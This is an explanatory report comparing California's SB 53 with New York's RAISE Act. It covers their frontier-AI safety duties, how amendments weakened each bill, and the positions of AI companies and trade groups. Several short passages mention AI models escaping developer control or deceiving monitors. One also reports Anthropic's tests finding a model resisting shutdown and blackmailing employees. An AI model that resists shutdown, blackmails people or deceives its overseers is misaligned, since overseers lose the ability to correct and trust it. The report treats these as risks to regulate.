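# Where frontier AI companies stood on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

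## What the two laws require and how they were passed

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) are the first US state laws aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. Both require the companies that build these models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the California bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept commitments under federal or European arrangements instead. Trade associations and investors opposed both bills, while Meta and Google said little under their own names.

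State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The RAISE Act came from Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. The first, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to follow safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and 30% for repeat offences.

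Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reprints his veto message at length. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He argued that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. He was open to state regulation, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

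He then commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In the report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risk, and drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about lung cancer. The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who warn in good faith of a danger, even when nobody has broken a law, and stressed independent evaluation of models.

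SB 53 follows much of this advice but departs from it by reserving its heaviest duties for companies above a revenue threshold. The group had cautioned against deciding coverage by company size, since a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the group's leaders nevertheless said the law moved the state towards the "trust but verify" principles of their report.

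The California Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. It passed the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### New York's signed bill and its replacement

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's final vote on SB 53, but Governor Hochul took another half a year to decide on it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains that, by custom, a New York governor can agree on changes with legislative leaders and sign the original bill, after which the legislature passes the changes as a separate bill, called a chapter amendment.

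In her memo on signing the RAISE Act, Hochul announced an agreement to "make certain clarifications", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But the amending bill repealed and replaced the entire signed text. It was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

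Much of the new text repeats California's word for word. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) note that Hochul never publicly explained the shift, and think she probably saw California's model as less exposed to an industry backlash. Both wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, whose president co-led the California working group. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes more directly to pressure from technology companies.

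### The duties side by side

The two laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

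Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

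The table is based on the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt |
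| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, comply with it and review it yearly | The same, but the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail" |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, at or before release of a new model; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The same |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
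| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation against staff who handle these risks; large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel | No provision |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
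| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services can fine companies that fail to register |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The safety framework is the main requirement in both laws. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a company considers a model dangerous, the measures it takes at each threshold, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The company, not the state, chooses the thresholds, publishes them, and can face a penalty for breaking its own rules. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements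 made in good faith.

The laws require little that the leading companies had not already promised. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones made little progress.

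The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it may sound. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury. The theft of a company's model would therefore not, by itself, trigger a report if nobody was physically hurt. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

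New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours will probably become the working deadline in both states, since a company whose model is used in both must meet it anyway. Both laws exempt incident reports from public records requests and instead provide for anonymised annual summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Phillips-Robins and Singer also point out that neither law gives officials a method for analysing the reports they receive.

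Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalty clauses in both laws cover only large frontier developers. California's whistleblower section, by contrast, applies to every frontier developer, and an employee who sues successfully can recover attorney's fees. The RAISE Act does not address whistleblowers, but Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest that New York's general whistleblower law may already apply.

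Two legal mechanisms, preemption and deemed compliance, matter for the companies' arguments. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, or state law overrides local law. SB 53 preempts any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Deemed compliance means that meeting one set of requirements counts as meeting another. Each state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is equivalent to or stricter than its own incident reporting rules, and a developer can then follow the federal version instead. New York also requires the developer to send it copies of the federal reports. Both statutes limit deemed compliance to incident reporting, so a company could not use it to replace its safety framework with a federal or European commitment.

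The laws differ more in the powers they give state agencies. New York's regulator may write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting by January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers that New York's rulemaking power could make the two laws diverge again.

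### Does New York require an audit?

The RAISE Act does not require independent audits, although several published summaries suggest that it does or once did. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audit duties among the act's obligations and gives a start date of July 2027. Cooley describes the current law correctly, but says that the act Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit and that the amendments removed it.

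New York's legislature removed the RAISE Act's audit requirement and whistleblower protections before it voted in June 2025, so the governor could not have bargained the audit away. The New York State Senate's first draft of the act (2025), from March of that year, required large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, and it had a section protecting whistleblowers. Neither provision is in the New York State Senate's text as passed (2025) or in the replacement that Hochul signed in March 2026. California's Assembly committee also confused the versions, crediting the RAISE Act with whistleblower protections but citing an earlier print of the bill.

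Both states kept a duty to disclose. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess its models, and each transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. On the plain wording, a developer could comply by reporting that they took no part. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that Illinois went further in 2026 by making a third-party audit compulsory. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second act in New York would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors, which suggests that the first act does not require them.

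### New York prepares to enforce

The new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On 10 November it opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. A private company has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and late filers risk penalties of $1,000 a day.

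Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. That is a fair reading of the thresholds, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company. The act requires DIGIT to publish a list of the companies that file. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

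### Positions on the record

The firmest evidence of where organisations stood on SB 53 is the list of registered positions in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, two days before the final vote. Anthropic was the only leading model developer among more than fifty listed supporters, which also included labour unions, the University of California, children's advocates and AI safety organisations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology businesses, registered outright opposition, as did the Consumer Technology Association and two other business groups.

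The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet took the softer position of "oppose unless amended", which in California means they would drop their opposition if the bill's author made the changes they specified. Some of the listed positions may have been out of date. The last major amendments had been printed only the week before, and the committee warned that advocates might not have had time to revise their positions.

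OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in neither column, but they may not have been neutral. A company can register a position, publish a statement or letter, privately lobby legislators and the governor's staff, or let a trade association speak for it. It may also send different messages through several of these channels at once. Private lobbying is the hardest to trace. An association's letter is poor evidence of any single member's position because it may reflect a compromise or the wishes of the members that cared most.

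*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup advocacy group Engine, states that OpenAI "had opposed similar earlier efforts" before it endorsed the Illinois bill. However, OpenAI registered no opposition to SB 53. It did publicly ask California to accept other governments' rules in place of the state's own.

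## What was cut from each bill before it became law

Amendments dated 5 September 2025, eight days before the final vote, removed many of SB 53's stricter provisions. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June with several provisions stronger than California's, but Governor Hochul and the legislature removed most of them in private talks in December.

### SB 53's last amendments

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. When the bill came back in September, the committee's analysis listed thirteen ways amendments had since narrowed it "to address opposition concerns".

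One amendment removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. Without them, the state has to rely on a company's documents, its incident reports and any whistleblowers to judge whether the company follows its own safety framework. The committee noted that the audits had matched the advice of Newsom's working group.

The amendments raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, so a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue has only the lighter duties. They also removed foundation models trained below the computing-power threshold, so a large company's smaller models are no longer covered.

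The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company at the new revenue threshold, that is a drop from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%, and for the biggest developers $1 million is trivial. The final version also replaced separate penalties for different kinds of violation with a single cap, and it ties the amount to severity.

The amendments made several kinds of incident reportable only once they had caused harm. The theft of model weights is the clearest case. An AI safety expert told the San Francisco Public Press (2026), which investigated the rewriting of both bills, that such a theft warrants an immediate report. A thief could alter the weights to remove the safeguards that stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon. The amended wording delays the report until somebody is hurt, when a warning is much less useful.

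Developers would also have had to publish risk assessments for models they use only inside the company. They now send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Outsiders therefore learn about a model's risks only when the company releases it. The committee considered the period before release particularly important because the most serious risks may appear then.

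Whistleblower protection for contractors was cut from SB 53. The committee pointed out that this leaves out auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) at outside firms. They may be the first to see a dangerous test result, and SB 53 does not protect them if they report it.

The amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, so any change of scope needs a new statute. They also preempted local rules, so a city such as San Francisco cannot set its own requirements. The committee's list also includes the good-faith defence for misleading statements and an exemption for dangerous information that anyone could already find in much the same form.

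### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's bill had already been cut once before its sponsors began negotiating with Hochul. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, included the audits and whistleblower rules and required some companies to write a safety plan before training began. For a first violation, it set fines of up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, rising to as much as 15% for later violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Bores thought existing labour law already covered most, if not all, of what the whistleblower section protected.

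The legislature printed its final version of the bill on 9 June 2025 and passed it three days later, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), replaced the percentage fines with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. The caps match the percentage fines for a developer that has spent $200 million on training and are lower for one that has spent more, so the change favoured the biggest spenders.

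The June bill's strictest provision banned developers from deploying any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine.

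Bores defended the ban in WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), arguing that a company whose own tests reveal an unreasonable risk should not release the model. Like California's working group, he drew a comparison with the tobacco industry. Industry lobbyists called the wording vague, and they had a point, since the bill never defined "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, who was not speaking as an opponent of the bill, said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted "reasonable".

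Another clause covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller model with similar abilities. Distillation can produce a capable model with far less computing power, so the model can fall below the 10^26 threshold. The June bill therefore treated a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

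The distillation clause mainly stopped companies the bill already covered from releasing powerful distilled models free of its rules. The bill's duties applied only to a developer that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company with one $6 million distilled model would have stayed outside the law even with the clause. Some supporters thought the clause did more. An anonymous source complained that removing it "let China off the hook", because DeepSeek reportedly used distillation.

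The June bill also required earlier warnings. A developer had 72 hours to report stolen weights, a serious failure of its controls, unauthorised use of a model, or a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. The duty applied if the event provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. State Senator Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors wrote the theft provision this way to close what they saw as a loophole in California's law.

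Hochul received the bill on 9 December and sent back a complete replacement the same day, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* first reported the replacement, citing two people who had reviewed the draft. City & State then obtained the draft, which struck out every line of the bill and put SB 53's wording in its place, almost unchanged (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025).

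The table compares the June bill, the draft as journalists described it, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final amendments.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft of December 2025 | Amendments signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
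| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Ban on deployment | No ban | No ban |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No special clause | No special clause |
| Theft of weights that injures nobody | Report if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | No report | No report |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours, including for reasonable belief | 15 days, for established incidents only | 72 hours, including for reasonable belief |
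| Safety plan | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the company "handles" each topic |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 and New York's final text both require companies to disclose some cases of a model deceiving its developer, even if nobody was harmed. Some press accounts of the rewrite therefore overstate one change, including Lapowsky's report that companies would have to disclose incidents only after harm had occurred.

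Without the ban, a company that finds a serious risk in its own tests can still release the model if it makes the required disclosures and has not promised in its framework to withhold such a model.

### What the sponsors won back

Three people with knowledge of the talks told City & State that lawmakers had received the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a veto looked likely. Hochul and the legislature reached a deal by her 19 December deadline.

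City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists what the sponsors recovered. They restored the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They got the words "in detail" into the law and changed "approaches" to "handles", which should make it harder for a company to comply with a page of general principles. They also secured a new state office with broader authority than California gave any agency. In the New York State Senate's press release for the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors also cited the $3 million fine for repeat violations and the fees developers pay towards the office.

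The office's power to make rules may be the most valuable of these gains. The office could probably use it to restore some of the early warnings that the amendments removed. Restoring the release ban would be much harder, because the act grants this power for the sake of "safety and transparency" and contains no duty to withhold a model.

Gounardes called the final RAISE Act the strongest law in the country. Bores said it proved that SB 53 was a first step, although some in the industry had wanted it to be the ceiling. But the San Francisco Public Press estimated that the provisions taken from California are about 95% identical to the original wording and that the fines are 90% lower than in the June bill. Gounardes told the newspaper in January 2026 that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that he hoped to change the law later.

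California's wording did add to New York's June bill. It lowered the threshold for mass casualties from 100 people to more than 50 and introduced transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and duties on frontier developers of every size.

Hochul wrote in her signing memo, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that when an unaffiliated company has modified a model, the original developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report. The final amendments contain no such sentence, so this part of the deal seems to have been dropped afterwards.

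### A costly model with almost no revenue

The change from training cost to revenue matters most for companies that spend heavily before they have much revenue. For example, a hypothetical start-up with no affiliates could have spent $400 million of investors' money on computing to train one model, using 3 × 10^26 operations. Its revenue last year was $20 million.

Under the June bill, this company is a large developer because its model meets both the computing and cost thresholds and its total spending exceeds $100 million. Before deploying the model, it must publish a safety plan, put safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It may not deploy the model if the risk is unreasonable. Breaking these rules can bring fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and possibly an injunction.

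Under the final act, the same company is a frontier developer but not a large one. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report that includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It is not required to have a safety framework or to register. The civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General could not use them against this company for breaking the rules that do apply to it.

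The June bill required a company to tell the state within 72 hours if hackers copied its model's weights and the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The final act requires no report of such a theft if nobody is hurt.

The gap is wider if the company only uses the model internally. The June bill counts most internal use as deployment, so the safety plan and the ban still apply. The final act counts only making a model available to others, so the company would not have to produce even the short report. Transformer gives Safe Superintelligence, the company led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as a possible example because it is thought to be training models on a large scale without generating revenue.

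The revenue test covers some developers that the cost test would have missed. The final act covers a company with $1 billion in revenue that trains a frontier model for $80 million, but the June bill would not have. As computing gets cheaper, more models will pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, so the cost test would have covered a shrinking share of them. The final act also counts the revenue of affiliates, so it covers a laboratory with no sales if a large corporation controls it. MultiState concluded that both tests cover the most advanced developers. That is probably true of the companies that now lead the market, but the revenue test can miss a well-funded newcomer with little revenue.

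### Who asked for the changes?

Most of the paper trail in California is not public. The San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener for records of his contacts with industry while he was amending SB 53. He did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release any because state law exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure.

The best remaining evidence is a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, which the committee reprinted in part. The three associations thanked Wiener for requiring less detail in safety frameworks and for changing the summaries in transparency reports. They still considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty applied. They argued that existing law protected whistleblowers. They called quarterly summaries of internal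 risks unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them from the state.

The cuts to penalties, public disclosure and whistleblower protection went in the direction these associations wanted, so it is reasonable to infer that their lobbying helped. But the reprinted passages do not mention audits or show that the associations requested any of those particular cuts.

The higher revenue threshold is harder to attribute to the associations. In the same letter, they objected to any test based on a developer's size and quoted the working group's warning against one. Raising the threshold to $500 million moved the bill further from what they said they wanted. Someone else may have asked for it, or Wiener may have wanted to spare smaller companies. Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies in its letter of support, but that does not show that it requested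 them. OpenAI's public request for deemed compliance matches none of the thirteen changes on the committee's list.

New York's record is fuller, and it shows that some opponents wanted no law at all. The technology trade association NetChoice argued in *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act* that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse of their tools and raise free speech problems by compelling companies to speak. The Chamber of Progress also asked for a veto, but Hochul granted neither request.

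The release ban is the cut that most closely matches a reported request. WSKG reported that lobbyists for AI companies and the wider technology sector had urged Hochul to drop it, but did not name the companies. Axios reported, also without names, that AI companies and start-ups wanted the bill to follow SB 53 more closely. No comparable reports single out the training-cost test, the distillation clause or the size of the fines. Hochul replaced the entire text, so those provisions could have been cut without anyone asking.

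Julie Samuels, president of the trade group Tech:NYC, told City & State and WSKG that New York should align with California, which would in effect create a national standard. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC called the alignment "a positive step" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025).

Lapowsky's anonymous sources, who plainly disliked Hochul's draft, gave a different account. They said that Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that the draft therefore went further than the group had asked. Lapowsky does not specify which language, and Tech:NYC declined to comment. Both accounts could be true, since a trade group may like individual clauses in one bill and still prefer the same law in two states. But Samuels's public statements, which support what Hochul did, are stronger evidence.

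Hochul chose a complete rewrite, objecting in her memo that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, a legal commentary, thought that business concerns had strongly influenced her. Gounardes recalled strong pressure from venture capitalists during the talks, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that a super PAC's advertising had frightened the governor. Her spokeswoman replied that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions. President Trump also signed an executive order against state AI laws while the bill was awaiting Hochul's signature, and WSKG reported that she acknowledged it had become part of her decision.

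## Anthropic's case for a state law before Congress acts

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after amendments removed audits from the bill and cut its fines. It was the first large AI developer to do so, and the legislature had less than a week left to pass the bill. Anthropic said then, as it had before, that it preferred a federal law. It backed the state bill because it expected Congress to be too slow and thought a law limited to disclosure could do some good in the meantime.

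### The argument of the endorsement

Anthropic (2025) began its endorsement by conceding its opponents' main point, that federal law would handle frontier AI safety better than a patchwork of state laws. But it argued that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Two months earlier, it had published a model law for use at state, federal or international level, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025). The company thought that agreeing on proper safety standards and testing methods could take months or years, and proposed disclosure in the meantime.

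Anthropic also argued for a light law because AI was progressing quickly. Testing methods go out of date within months, it said, so a law that specified particular tests would soon require the wrong ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this complaint about SB 1047 in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying that Anthropic had seen a good idea in the bill but had "mixed feelings" because the tests it required would be too rigid. SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer, so a company can adopt a better one without waiting for the legislature.

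These two uses of the same premise conflict. If dangerous capabilities may arrive before Congress acts, a law that lets a company release a model whatever its tests show offers weak protection. Anthropic partly addressed this in its July proposal, saying that people disagree about whether and when AI models could cause a catastrophe, and that disclosure would give lawmakers evidence for deciding whether to go further. That is a reasonable case for disclosure as a first step, but it relies on lawmakers passing any stronger rules in time.

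Anthropic also wrote in its endorsement that the bill's duties resembled what AI companies already did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, had been public since 2023, and the company released a system card (a long document on a model's abilities, tests and risks) with each new model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic's tests of Claude 4 had found behaviour such as resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees. He said Anthropic had run such tests while growing fast, so other large companies could do the same.

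### Why make a voluntary practice compulsory?

Anthropic argued that a law was useful even if the leading companies already did most of what it required, because they might stop. It said that as models became more powerful, companies would have growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a legal duty would create a level playing field. Newsom's working group had also warned of a race to the bottom, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

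This is a collective-action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B both test their models thoroughly and publish the results. A company that cut back would save $20 million on its next model. It would also release the model sooner and take $30 million of business from the other company, unless that company had cut back too. But each company that cuts back makes a serious accident more likely, and the backlash would hurt both companies. This extra risk costs each of them $25 million for every company that cuts back.

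| Change in profit, $ million | B keeps disclosing | B cuts back |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps disclosing** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −55, B: +25 |
| **A cuts back** | A: +25, B: −55 | A: −30, B: −30 |

Each company is $25 million better off if it cuts back, whatever the other does. So both cut back and each loses $30 million, although both would have preferred to carry on as before. A promise by A not to cut back does not help, because B still gains by cutting back if A keeps its word. A law that binds both companies can keep them from cutting back.

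In this example, though, the law works only if breaking it costs a company more than $25 million, and SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from the embarrassment of a public lawsuit, lost customers, and the risk that an employee reports the violation. For a company with billions in revenue, these may well matter more than the fine. Still, Anthropic's argument would be stronger with a larger penalty, which Anthropic did not ask for in its endorsement.

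Another gap is that SB 53 requires a large developer to have a safety framework and follow it, but lets the developer weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published in December, says only that the law ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly", which leaves them free to do so publicly. Having to disclose the change should deter some companies, since customers, journalists and lawmakers would see it, but the law sets no minimum standard for the commitments.

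Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains voluntary, and its changelog lists five versions between February and July 2026. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and said that the voluntary policy might go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but probably not for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, unless Anthropic had also misled the public about it.

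### What Anthropic found too weak

Anthropic listed three weaknesses in SB 53 when it endorsed the bill. It accepted the threshold of 10^26 computing operations as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It also thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

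The September amendments had just weakened the bill on the last of these points by removing the Attorney General's power to adjust its scope. On detail, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose. Anthropic still endorsed the bill without conditions. Its list of weaknesses did not include the loss of independent audits, the tenfold cut in the maximum fine or the narrower duty to report stolen model weights.

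New York later partly met two of the three requests, by requiring frameworks to be written "in detail" and by giving its new office the power to make rules. Yet Anthropic had been much less enthusiastic about New York's bill than about California's.

### Jack Clark's objections to the RAISE Act

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, posted a thread about the RAISE Act on X on 13 June 2025, the day after New York's legislature passed it. He wrote that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns despite some improvements. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) reported that the company had not taken an official position.

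Clark's first complaint was that some key definitions were so broad or unclear that developers would struggle to know how to comply. Assemblymember Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, replied on X and called parts of the thread misleading. The table lists Clark's other complaints and Bores's replies.

| Clark's concern | Bores's reply |
|---|---|
| A developer might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action | A right to correct violations first would leave enforcement by the Attorney General "effectively toothless" |
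| A very broad definition of a safety incident, with 72 hours to report, would produce needless reports that distract from serious problems | Financial companies have the same deadline for cyber incidents, and the first report can be short |
| Fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations would be "a real risk to smaller companies" | Courts usually keep the largest fines for severe violations, and the bill covers only companies that spend over $100 million on training |

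Bores added that Anthropic had repeatedly stressed the urgency of these risks to public safety, but that Clark's thread showed none of that urgency. State Senator Gounardes, the other sponsor, told Zeff that Clark's criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill to exclude small companies. Clark did not ask Hochul to veto the bill, but Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported his concerns alongside a call for a veto from the trade association CCIA.

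Bores was right about smaller companies, because a company that has spent $100 million on computing is not small in any ordinary sense. The strongest example for Clark's argument is a well-funded start-up with almost no sales, but very few such companies train frontier models.

Clark's complaint about the definitions was stronger, and Hochul made a similar one in December, Berman and Oberfield reported. His point about correcting mistakes looks odd in hindsight, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three months later, and that bill doesn't give developers a right to correct mistakes either.

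The same month, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) published a general answer to objections like Clark's in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a reply to three other critics of the RAISE Act and SB 1047. He argued that such objections would count against any law, because every law has some vague terms and any fine hurts a small company more than a large one. He wrote that rejecting a state bill and waiting for Congress makes sense only if the critic can describe a better law and has reason to think Congress will offer it.

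In July, Anthropic described the law it would prefer, but it had no good reason to expect Congress to pass it. By September it was arguing, much as Salib did, that an imperfect state law now was worth more than a federal law that might not pass.

### Why Anthropic supported the amended act

Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it in December. Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, stressed in a statement to the New York Times that two of the country's largest states now had AI transparency laws (quoted in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Anthropic again called for federal legislation.

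The RAISE Act had changed far more than Anthropic's view of it had. In June, Clark wrote that state bills should be narrowly focused on transparency and not too prescriptive. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Amodei said almost the same in an essay that month. The June bill did not meet this standard because of its release ban. The rewrite removed the ban and adopted most of California's wording, so Anthropic could hardly have opposed it after endorsing SB 53.

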